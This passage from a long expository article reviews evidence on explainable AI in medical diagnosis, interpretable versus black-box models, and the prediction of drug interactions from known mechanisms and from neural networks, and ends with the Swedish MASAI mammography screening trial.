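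When the biased model responded to a patient's age, the heat map highlighted bones outside the lungs, because older people have less dense bones. A clinician had to notice that these bones have nothing to do with pneumonia, then conclude that the score was worthless. Many clinicians didn't draw that conclusion, even though the explanation was faithful enough to reveal the fault. However, they saw only three biased cases each, and people who worked with the model for months might learn to recognise the pattern.

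### Reasons that persuade

A written explanation is easier to understand than a heat map. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested both, along with two other ways of presenting a prediction, in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether the spot shown was a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A classifier gave the right answer for 10 of the 12. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map, similar pictures with the same label, or reasons written by a language model. The language model received the classifier's answer and wrote a justification for it.

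| What people saw | Change when the classifier was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The changes are in percentage points of accuracy. Formats that helped more when the classifier was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Written reasons were best overall only because the classifier was usually right. If people kept responding the same way, written reasons would be worse than the prediction alone once the classifier's accuracy fell below about 58 per cent.

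The language model rarely invented anything. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the language model wrote that the two halves of the mole didn't match. Asymmetry is on the standard checklist for melanoma, so this sounded like good evidence to anyone who didn't know that harmless moles can be irregular too.

In the second experiment, 153 primary-care doctors had the harder task of naming the skin disease in each photograph. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 points and written reasons by 17.7. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. But the difference between the two was not significant (*p* = 0.268), so written reasons may not have held the doctors back.

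Wrong advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy. Xuhai Xu, the lead author, told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the machine's against it, while lay people may use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the doctors also had little accuracy to lose, because they were right in about one case in nine. Doctors who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the machine's wrong diagnosis were no less accurate than before.

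Xu and colleagues tried to address this by giving 320 medical students the same task. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the machine was right. But people who know little dermatology will seldom be right without help, however sceptical they are of the machine, so this comparison has the same weakness.

One benefit of written reasons was that doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without the machine (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.08). But when doctors saw the advice before making their own diagnosis, the share who were deferential rose most with written reasons, by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis first, although the order made no significant difference to final accuracy.

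### Trials in which explanations helped

Doctors can also make mistakes by ignoring a machine that is right. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 CT scans. In separate sessions, they read every scan unaided, with the machine's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. With the annotations, they ignored correct advice less often and performed better, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

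*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published what appears to be the same trial. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 84 per cent. This figure compares annotated advice with no AI advice, so it includes the benefit of the prediction itself.

Readers in this trial made more mistakes by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. This was partly because the machine gave correct advice on 40 of 50 scans and wrong advice on 10. A reader who rejected a tenth of the correct advice would make four mistakes, while one who accepted three-tenths of the wrong advice would make three.

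The annotations also let a radiologist look at the marked spot and check whether there is blood. Bright bones on a chest X-ray are much less direct evidence, because the clinician must work out what they imply about the model. But annotations are less useful when the machine misses a haemorrhage, because there is then no mark to check.

Heat maps seem to have helped radiologists reject wrong advice in a study of mammograms led by Filippo Pesapane. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers changed 30 per cent of the machine's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the advice before deciding, they followed 36.1 per cent of the altered recommendations without heat maps and 17.8 per cent with them. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because all six used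 the heat maps in the last of three sessions, after they had read the same mammograms twice.

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested 76 dermatologists with a model that named recognised signs of melanoma and showed where they were. The dermatologists' accuracy was 79.9 per cent with predictions alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations. Thirty-four of them improved and 20 got worse. The study has the same weakness, because the dermatologists saw the explanations on their second pass through the same pictures.

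*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by assigning 101 radiologists to separate groups. All of them diagnosed the same 20 published cases, and most had advice from the language model GPT-4. Those who read its step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who saw little more than its diagnosis. But GPT-4 was right in 16 cases when it wrote out its steps and in 15 when it didn't. One case in 20 equals five percentage points, so the more accurate advice may explain part of the gap.

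Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed advice with step-by-step reasoning 30.4 per cent of the time and advice without reasoning 30.6 per cent. The benefit of the reasoning remained after the team adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it was no longer statistically significant when they compared only cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong. The reasoning may have helped radiologists recognise good advice without helping them recognise bad advice.

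Stronger evidence is scarce. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found a low risk of bias in only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent). In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5 per cent accurate at reading brain scans unaided, 87.7 per cent with a machine's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with heat maps as well. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

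### The asthma rule

Engineers can build a model that people can read instead of trying to explain one that they can't. The best-known argument for this comes from a 1990s project that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* in 2015. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network gave the most accurate predictions. Another program learned readable rules from the same data, including one that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma.

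The doctors on the project knew that pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma and that hospitals often sent such patients straight to intensive care, which explained the rule. Suppose pneumonia would kill 15 per cent of patients with asthma under ordinary care but kills only 5 per cent in intensive care, while it kills 10 per cent of other patients. The records contain only the 5 and 10 per cent death rates, so a program will rank asthma patients as the safer group. If a hospital then sent them home, they would lose the care that had lowered their death rate.

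The network had learned from the same records and had probably picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they had no way to find out what other similar patterns it had learned, so they decided not to use the network on patients.

Caruana and colleagues later built a model that was nearly as easy to read as a list of rules. It adds up separate contributions:

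*log-odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + … + f₄₆(asthma)*

The log-odds is a form of probability that can be added up in this way, and *b* is a constant. Each *f* is a curve that a doctor can look at, or two values for a yes-or-no factor such as asthma. The full model also has terms for some pairs of factors, which a doctor can view as coloured grids. The model again gave asthma a negative contribution, and it did the same for chronic lung disease. A doctor can set such a term to zero without changing the rest of the model.

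To see the error, a doctor needed to know how asthma affects pneumonia, how hospitals treated these patients, and that the deaths in the records occurred after treatment. If the model had assigned a surprising contribution to a factor nobody understood, the doctor could have read it just as easily but couldn't have told whether it was a mistake or a discovery.

The doctors also had an easier job than the clinicians in the trials. They examined the whole model once, before anyone used it, and a single correction would protect every later patient. Seeing how a model works can be less helpful while making a decision. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to use a model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. People who saw how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but worse at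 noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra detail overloaded the participants.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use readable models wherever a mistake could do serious harm. She points out that a separate explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know when. It can also reproduce the model's answers using different factors from those the model uses. In one of her examples, heat maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on a picture of a dog.

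Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. Her best evidence comes from structured data (tables of meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure). COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 facts about each person. Rudin reports that three short rules based on age and past crimes are equally accurate. Using fewer facts also reduces the chance of clerical errors. If people mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

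The pneumonia data support her. Caruana's additive model had an AUC of 0.858, slightly higher than the 0.846 for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and is much harder to read.

Free text is harder for a model simple enough for people to follow, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018), James Mullenbach and colleagues compared programs that assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. A simple model that gave each word a weight scored 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a neural network scored 0.54. The network highlighted the passages behind each code but didn't show how it combined them.

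Engineers can build an image model that first scores signs doctors already use, then bases its diagnosis on those scores. A doctor can correct a score and see how the diagnosis changes. In an example from *MICA* (2024), correcting the score for irregular streaks changed the diagnosis from a harmless mole to melanoma.

Rudin thinks engineers can make image models more readable in this way without losing accuracy. Chanda and colleagues' model gives this view some support. It was 86.5 per cent accurate on the team's main test images, compared with 83.6 per cent for an ordinary network, and the two were almost equal on images from elsewhere (76.9 and 77.1 per cent). But an earlier version, trained only on pictures annotated by dermatologists, did less well on new images. The team fixed this by adding an output layer that also learned from pictures without annotations. If that layer uses anything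 besides the named signs, the model gained accuracy by becoming less readable.

Dermatologists already had names for many signs of melanoma, but eye doctors had no comparable set of signs for telling a man's retina from a woman's. Familiar eye measurements did much worse at this than the best network, though they were tested on different patients. A model limited to signs that doctors can name would miss whatever else that network used.

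## Drug interactions: from known mechanisms to unexplained predictions

Pharmacologists can name the cause of many drug interactions and calculate how large the effect will be. Drug interactions therefore allow a comparison between predictions that people understand and predictions that they don't. Testing every combination is impractical because there are so many. Ten drugs make 45 pairs, 120 triples and 1,013 combinations of two or more in total. Katzir, Cokol and colleagues (2019) point out in *Prediction of ultra-high-order antibiotic combinations based on pairwise interactions* that ten drugs at ten doses each give about 10^10 mixtures. A laboratory that tested a thousand a day would need more than 27,000 years.

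### When one drug blocks the clearance of another

The body gets rid of many drugs by means of enzymes in the liver, which change them chemically. If a second drug blocks the enzyme, the first stays in the blood for longer. Pharmacologists measure this as exposure, the concentration in the blood added up over time. *A Review of CYP-Mediated Drug Interactions* gives the usual formula for the rise, which comes from Rowland and Matin:

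*exposure ratio = 1 / (f / (1 + I/K) + (1 − f))*

Here *f* is the share of the drug's clearance that goes through the enzyme, *I* is the concentration of the inhibitor, and *K* is the concentration at which the inhibitor halves the enzyme's activity. Suppose the enzyme handles 90 per cent of the clearance and the inhibitor cuts its activity tenfold. Then 9 per cent of the original clearance remains through the enzyme and 10 per cent through other routes, so exposure rises to 1 / 0.19, or about 5.3 times its normal level. If the enzyme handled only half the clearance, the same inhibitor would raise exposure to 1.8 times its normal level.

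People can check this prediction with blood samples, understand why exposure rises, and do the calculation for a new pair of drugs. The formula also shows which interactions are worth worrying about. According to the review, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends studies in people when one enzyme accounts for at least 25 per cent of a drug's clearance. At exactly 25 per cent, even blocking the enzyme completely would raise exposure by only a third.

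### Two inhibitors at once

Mikko Niemi and colleagues (2003) gave healthy volunteers repaglinide, a diabetes drug, after three days of treatment with the antifungal drug itraconazole, the cholesterol drug gemfibrozil, or both. Itraconazole raised exposure to repaglinide to 1.4 times its usual level, gemfibrozil to 8.1 times, and the two together to 19.4 times. Multiplying the separate effects would have predicted only 11.3 times. Too much repaglinide can push blood sugar dangerously low.

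Such a result can occur when more than one enzyme clears a drug. *Risk assessment and molecular mechanism study of drug-drug interactions* uses a version of the formula that adds up the clearance that remains through each enzyme. Suppose one enzyme handles 80 per cent of a drug's clearance and another handles 20 per cent. One inhibitor cuts the first enzyme's activity tenfold, and a second inhibitor cuts the other's fivefold. Alone, the inhibitors raise exposure to 3.6 and 1.2 times its normal level, because the uninhibited enzyme still clears some of the drug. Together they leave 8 + 4 = 12 per cent of the clearance, so exposure rises to 8.3 times its normal level, about twice the product of the single effects.

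But two enzymes cannot account for all of Niemi's figures. A 1.4-fold rise means that itraconazole removed 29 per cent of the clearance, and an 8.1-fold rise means that gemfibrozil removed 88 per cent. These add up to 117 per cent, which would be impossible if each drug only blocked a different enzyme, so at least one of them must also do something else.

Kudo, Hisaka and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of the repaglinide concentration increase produced by gemfibrozil and itraconazole*, also accounted for the transporter protein that must carry repaglinide from the blood into the liver cells before the enzymes can break it down. Gemfibrozil interferes with this transporter too. In their first, simpler calculation, gemfibrozil halved the uptake, which doubles exposure regardless of how active the enzymes are. The table shows the activity that the same calculation implies for the two enzymes,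 as percentages of their normal combined activity.

| Taken with repaglinide | CYP2C8 | CYP3A4 | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Itraconazole | 85 | 3 | 88 |
| Gemfibrozil | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Both | 4 | 3 | 7 |

CYP3A4 normally metabolizes only a small share of the drug, so blocking it has little effect. But once gemfibrozil has blocked nearly all CYP2C8 activity, CYP3A4 accounts for four-fifths of the remaining metabolism, and itraconazole blocks most of that.

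Kudo and colleagues then simulated the concentrations of all the drugs over time and got increases of 1.2, 6.5 and 24.3 times, compared with the 1.4, 8.1 and 19.4 times that Niemi measured. The simulation therefore explains why the joint effect is so large, but not its exact size. To fit the data, they also had to set itraconazole's potency at about six times an earlier estimate from people, which was itself nearly 500 times the potency suggested by test-tube experiments. But the same model reproduced the results of later experiments in which volunteers took gemfibrozil at other doses and times.

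People who know only part of a mechanism can still predict wrongly from it. In test tubes, gemfibrozil inhibits another enzyme, CYP2C9, more strongly than CYP2C8. Nateglinide, a diabetes drug similar to repaglinide, depends on CYP2C9 and CYP3A4, so it looked just as vulnerable to gemfibrozil. But Niemi, Backman and colleagues (2005) found that taking gemfibrozil and itraconazole together had only a minor effect on nateglinide. A later discovery probably explains the difference. The body turns gemfibrozil into a related substance that permanently disables CYP2C8, so the interaction with repaglinide outlasts gemfibrozil and takes about 96 hours to wear off.

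The size of the interaction is fairly reproducible. *A Phenotyping Tool for Seven Cytochrome P450 Enzymes and Two Transporters* (2025) found that gemfibrozil raised repaglinide exposure 7.5-fold (90 per cent confidence interval, 5.9 to 9.5). Individual patients vary more. Kudo and colleagues cite studies in which people with one variant of the transporter gene had 1.7 to 2.9 times the usual exposure without taking a second drug.

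### Predicting mixtures from pairs

Antibiotic researchers have tried to predict mixtures without knowing any mechanism. They measure how fast bacteria grow with a drug, as a fraction of their growth without it. The usual baseline is Bliss independence, after Chester Bliss, who proposed it in 1939. If two drugs do not affect each other, their growth fractions multiply:

*g₁₂ = g₁ × g₂*

A drug that leaves 60 per cent of normal bacterial growth and one that leaves 50 per cent should together leave 30 per cent. The drugs are synergistic if the bacteria grow less than that and antagonistic if they grow more.

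Wood, Nishida and colleagues (2012) asked in *Mechanism-Independent Method for Predicting Response to Multidrug Combinations in Bacteria* whether the interactions between pairs of drugs are enough to predict the effects of larger combinations. One of their examples combines chloramphenicol, ofloxacin and trimethoprim, which individually left bacterial growth of 0.58, 0.47 and 0.39.

| Mixture | Bliss independence | Measured growth |
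|---|---|---|
| Chloramphenicol + ofloxacin | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Ofloxacin + trimethoprim | 0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Chloramphenicol + trimethoprim | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| All three | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Every pair departs from Bliss independence, yet the three drugs together behave as if they were independent. Wood and colleagues' formula suggests why. It starts from the Bliss prediction and adds each pair's departure from Bliss, *d*, scaled down by the effect of the third drug:

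*g₁₂₃ = g₁g₂g₃ + g₁d₂₃ + g₂d₁₃ + g₃d₁₂*

For these drugs, the pair formula gives 0.11 − 0.11 − 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.07. The strong synergy in one pair and the strong antagonism in another nearly cancel. The Bliss prediction was closer in this case, but across the main experiments with three and four drugs, the pair formula accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in growth, compared with 33 per cent for Bliss independence.

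The formula applies only to the exact doses at which someone has measured the pairs. Zimmer, Katzir and colleagues (2016) removed this limit in *Prediction of multidimensional drug dose responses based on measurements of drug pairs*. They supposed that each drug changes the effective dose of the others:

*effective dose of A = dose of A / (1 + a × x / (1 + x))*

where *x* is the effective dose of drug B divided by the dose of B that halves growth, and *a* measures how strongly B acts on A. Salicylate, the active component of aspirin, makes bacteria pump other drugs out of the cell. Its *a* for ofloxacin is 7.2. At *x* = 1, the bottom of the fraction is 1 + 7.2 / 2 = 4.6, so ofloxacin works as if its dose were 22 per cent of what the researchers added. With more drugs, the dose is divided by one such factor for each of the others. The model then looks up the growth that each effective dose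 allows and multiplies the results, as Bliss did.

About ten measurements are enough to find both values of *a* for a pair. Katzir and colleagues measured all 45 pairs of ten antibiotics and predicted the growth of *E. coli* in 115 mixtures of three to ten drugs. The predictions accounted for 88 to 96 per cent of the variation, depending on the number of drugs. None of the mixtures differed significantly from its prediction, although the team repeated each only two or three times and could have missed moderate differences.

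The model uses two values for each pair of drugs and two for each drug's dose curve. For ten drugs, it is a short rule in the sense that 110 numbers replace a table of 10^10 mixtures. A microbiologist can check its predictions in a dish, follow how the pairs combine, and work out the three-drug formula on paper. But with ten drugs, each effective dose depends on the other nine, and a computer has to solve the equations together.

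The values of *a* remain mostly unexplained. The value for salicylate has a known cause, but Chevereau and Bollenbach (2015) note in *Systematic discovery of drug interaction mechanisms* that the causes of most such interactions are unknown. They tested pairs of antibiotics on strains of *E. coli* that each lacked one gene, and found that several unexplained interactions depended on how the cell makes certain sugar chains and ATP, its energy-carrying molecule. So people can use the pair rule to predict the effect of a mixture of ten drugs even when nobody knows why two of them interact.

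### Higher-order interactions

This works only if combinations of three or more drugs rarely have effects that can't be predicted from the effects of pairs. Tekin, White and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli*. They tested eight antibiotics at three concentrations, in 1,512 combinations of three drugs, 5,670 of four and 13,608 of five. These higher-order interactions became more common as they added drugs, and a growing share were antagonistic.

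For three drugs, Tekin and colleagues' measure is the observed growth minus the growth predicted by Wood and colleagues' formula, which in the example above is 0.11 − 0.07 = 0.04. They rescale such differences and count an interaction when the result passes a cut-off. A formula can therefore account for 90 per cent of the variation in growth while many individual mixtures still count as higher-order interactions. Noise may add to the count, since the three-drug measure combines seven separate growth rates, each with its own error.

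The two teams also dosed their mixtures differently. Tekin and colleagues kept each drug at the same concentration however many they combined, while Katzir and colleagues diluted the drugs, so that a mixture of ten contained each at a tenth of its single-drug dose. Higher-order effects may be stronger at full concentration, where the pair model has been tested less.

Part of the disagreement is about what needs explaining. The most synergistic mixture in Katzir and colleagues' *E. coli* experiments contained four drugs and needed only half the dose predicted by Bliss independence, which multiplies the drugs' effects. But three of the four probably attack the same target in the cell, which makes them more like extra doses of one drug. Under Loewe additivity, a baseline that adds doses instead, the same mixture shows no interaction. Katzir and colleagues conclude that whether an interaction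 counts as higher-order depends on the baseline. In reply to such models, Tekin and colleagues argue that a better formula for combining pair effects doesn't explain the interactions away.

In these experiments, someone who knows how each pair of drugs interacts can usually predict the effect of the whole mixture, at least for diluted drugs. That ability is what matters for comprehension. But each experiment measured only one number, either the growth of bacteria or, in one of Zimmer and colleagues' tests, the survival of cancer cells. In a patient, a mixture can protect one organ and damage another, which a growth rate doesn't measure.

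### How a network predicts an interaction

Few pairs of drugs have been studied in experiments as thorough as those on repaglinide. Researchers therefore train neural networks on known interactions to predict others. An influential early network was Decagon, which Marinka Zitnik, Monica Agrawal and Jure Leskovec described in *Modeling polypharmacy side effects with graph convolutional networks* (2018).

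1. The researchers build a graph, a set of points joined by links. The points are 645 drugs and about 19,000 proteins. Links record which proteins each drug acts on, which proteins act on each other, and which of 964 side effects people have reported for each pair of drugs.
2. The network gives every point a list of numbers. It updates each list by combining it with the lists of neighbouring points, using learned weights, and then does this again. A drug's final list therefore depends on its targets and on what those targets affect.
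3. For two drugs and one side effect, the network multiplies each number in one drug's list by each number in the other's, weights the products in a way specific to that side effect, and adds them up. It turns the total into a probability.
4. During training, the weights shift so that recorded side effects get high probabilities and randomly chosen pairs get low ones.

Decagon reached an AUC of 0.87 on drug pairs that the researchers had held back. They also searched the medical literature for ten of the model's most confident new predictions and found support for five. A person can read the graph and the steps, but the final score is a sum of about a thousand products of numbers that don't stand for any named property.

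DeepDDI, which Jae Yong Ryu, Hyun Uk Kim and Sang Yup Lee published the same year, predicts interactions from the drugs' chemical structures. It compares each drug's structure with those of about 2,000 others, condenses the similarities into a short list of numbers, and feeds the lists for both drugs to a network. The network picks one or more of 86 types of interaction, and the program prints each as a sentence, such as that one drug may slow the breakdown of the other. The team reported 92.4 per cent accuracy. The sentence is a label, and the network can choose it without any calculation about enzymes, even though it reads like a pharmacologist's explanation.

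Researchers have since turned to language models. Gabriele De Vito, Filomena Ferrucci and Athanasios Angelakis (2025) compared 18 of them in *LLMs for Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction*, giving each model the drugs' structures, related genes and target organisms as text. After further training on known interactions, the small model Phi-3.5 detected 97.8 per cent of the interacting pairs and classified 91.9 per cent of all pairs correctly.

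Half the pairs in that test interacted, and the figures imply a false alarm on about 14 per cent of the rest. If only 50 pairs in 1,000 interacted, the model would flag 49 of them along with 133 harmless ones, so nearly three alarms in four would be false. A pharmacist without a reason for each alarm would have no quick way to tell which were real.

### Drugs that the network has not seen

These tests usually hold back drug pairs at random. Both drugs in a held-back pair still appear in many training pairs, so a network can do well by learning which drugs interact with nearly everything. This shortcut fails when a new drug comes on the market. In *A multimodal deep learning framework for predicting drug–drug interaction events*, Yifan Deng and colleagues (2020) measured the difference using 572 drugs and 65 kinds of interaction, and compared DeepDDI with their own network, DDIMDL.

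| Test pairs | DeepDDI | DDIMDL |
|---|---|---|
| Both drugs seen in training | 84% | 89% |
| One drug new | 58% | 64% |
| Both drugs new | 36% | 41% |

The networks still did better than always guessing the most common kind of interaction, which would have been right about a quarter of the time, so they had learned something general about chemistry. The drop is smaller by other measures. Pieter Dewulf and colleagues (2021) trained a model on Decagon's data, and its AUC fell from 0.957 in the easiest setting to 0.843 in the hardest, which tested it on drugs it had not seen in training.

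Interactions may be even harder to predict for really new drugs, because these often differ in structure from older ones. Zhenqian Shen and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Benchmarking drug-drug interaction prediction methods* by testing ten methods on drugs unlike those in the training data. Most became much less accurate, though methods that used language models or written descriptions of the drugs lost less accuracy. The enzyme formula doesn't rely on a new drug's similarity to older ones, so a pharmacologist can apply it as soon as a laboratory has measured how the body clears the drug.

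### A prediction that later gained a mechanism

A statistical prediction can also help people find an explanation. Tal Lorberbaum and colleagues (2016) searched 1.8 million reports of side effects for pairs of drugs that lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to activate and recover electrically. A long QT interval can lead to a fatal heart rhythm disturbance. Because many reports don't mention the interval, the researchers also looked for the pattern of other side effects that drugs with this risk tend to share.

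The leading candidate was the combination of ceftriaxone, a common antibiotic, and lansoprazole, which reduces stomach acid. There was no obvious reason to suspect either drug. The team checked the pair in the records of 380,000 patients at their own hospital. *Ceftriaxone and the Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia, Cardiac Arrest, and Death* (2023) reports that, compared with patients who took only one of the drugs, the interval was on average 12 milliseconds longer in men who took both and 9 milliseconds longer in women who did.

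Drugs that lengthen the interval usually do so by blocking the hERG channel, through which potassium leaves heart cells as they recover. The researchers therefore tested the two drugs on this channel in the laboratory. Together, the drugs blocked it at concentrations that occur in patients. Lansoprazole with cefuroxime, a related antibiotic that the reports had not implicated, had no significant effect in either the records or the laboratory.

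The 2023 study then followed 31,152 hospital patients on ceftriaxone. Among those who also took lansoprazole, the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm or cardiac arrest was 1.7 percentage points higher than among those who took another drug of the same class, and the risk of death in hospital was 7.4 points higher. The increase in heart events fits the mechanism, but the increase in deaths is harder to attribute to it, because the extra recorded heart events could account for less than a quarter of the extra deaths. Either hospitals failed to record many fatal heart events, or the patients on lansoprazole were sicker in ways the analysis didn't correct for.

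The explanation is also incomplete. *Unexpected Sudden Deaths Following the Co-administration of Ceftriaxone and Lansoprazole* (2024) calls the precise mechanism elusive. People know which channel the drugs block together, but not why ceftriaxone has the effect and cefuroxime doesn't. Lorberbaum and colleagues tested only their top candidate in the laboratory, so their success doesn't show how often such predictions turn out to have a mechanism.

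### Paths through a knowledge graph

Some newer tools offer a reason along with the prediction. They use a knowledge graph, in which each link records a fact, such as that a drug inhibits an enzyme. To explain why itraconazole affects repaglinide, a program can display the path

itraconazole → inhibits → CYP3A4 → breaks down → repaglinide

A pharmacist can look up both links, and in this case the path is a real mechanism.

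The best-known tool of this kind is TxGNN, which Kexin Huang, Payal Chandak and colleagues (2024) presented in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*. It predicts which existing drugs might treat a disease or harm patients who have it, rather than how drugs interact, but its explanations take the same form. A separate component learns which links the network does not need, removes them, and builds paths from the rest. In a trial with 12 clinicians and scientists, participants judged the predictions more accurately and confidently when they saw the paths.

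A plausible path is easy to find whether or not the network used it. In a graph of 100,000 points with 60 links each, about 60 × 60 × 60 = 216,000 three-step routes start from any point, or roughly two for every destination. Well-studied drugs and proteins have many more. Stephen Bonner and colleagues (2022) found that programs trained on such graphs tend to rank heavily linked points highly whatever the question, and may respond more to the number of links than to the biology those links record. If a network suggests a drug because it is well studied, a path through one of the drug's targets would be true and readable but would not explain why the network suggested it.

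Researchers can test whether a prediction depends on a path by deleting the path's links and running the prediction again. TxGNN does better on this test than tools that search for a path after the prediction is made. Its accuracy hardly changed when the network kept only the links that the explainer had marked as important, and fell clearly when those links were removed. This is good evidence that the marked links matter as a group, but weaker evidence for the few paths that clinicians see, which leave out many of the marked links and all of the weights that combine them.

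Even a faithful path may be a poor reason to believe a prediction, because it doesn't show how large each effect is. Gemfibrozil inhibits CYP2C9, which breaks down nateglinide, so that path looks as convincing as the one through CYP2C8 to repaglinide. But gemfibrozil is dangerous with repaglinide and has only a minor effect with nateglinide. To tell the two cases apart, a pharmacist needs to know how much of each drug's clearance depends on the enzyme in its path, and how strongly gemfibrozil inhibits that enzyme in a living person.

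## Relying on answers that can be checked but not followed

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In his 2019 essay *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London used these examples to argue that doctors can rely on a tool they don't understand if careful tests show that it works.

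London compares medicine with structural engineering. An engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because people know most of the relevant physics. Medical theories are much less complete, and about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting a plausible explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. A series of trials eventually showed that this was false. London concludes that regulators should limit each program to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless those models have some benefit that makes up for their lower accuracy.

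He also reinterprets the asthma rule, arguing that the model was right about how often patients with asthma died under the usual care, and that deciding whom to send home is a different question. This is a fair point, but it also shows that the right test can be hard to run. A test on other patients' records would have confirmed the rule. If the doctors couldn't have read it, they might have discovered the danger only by sending people with asthma home.

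### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the argument a more general form, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor may believe a program's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They take four kinds of evidence for this from earlier work on computer simulations:

- comparisons of the output with known solutions and with experimental data
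- tests of whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of its simplifications
- the past successes and failures of such systems
- the judgement of experts

They doubt that explanations can replace this evidence. If a second program produces a heat map to explain the first, a doctor needs a reason to trust the heat map, and the second program may be just as hard to inspect.

Durán and Jongsma don't think a reliable answer settles what to do. Suppose a program correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction and put safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) began their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, with this gap between believing a result and acting on it. They found some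 of Durán and Jongsma's case compelling but still saw reasons for fear.

A doctor can choose between antibiotics and waiting without knowing how the network works, but needs to know how often its predictions are right for babies like the one being treated. A trial can supply that figure only for the kinds of patients, equipment and staff it included.

### The Swedish screening trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, tested this approach. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

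The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These include cancers the radiologists missed and cancers that grew quickly afterwards. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the first row come from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

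| Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, shows why the trial had to be so large. Among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Even with that many women, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052).

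The researchers aimed to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 per cent higher with AI. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial therefore met its aim, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless reported "Fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without.

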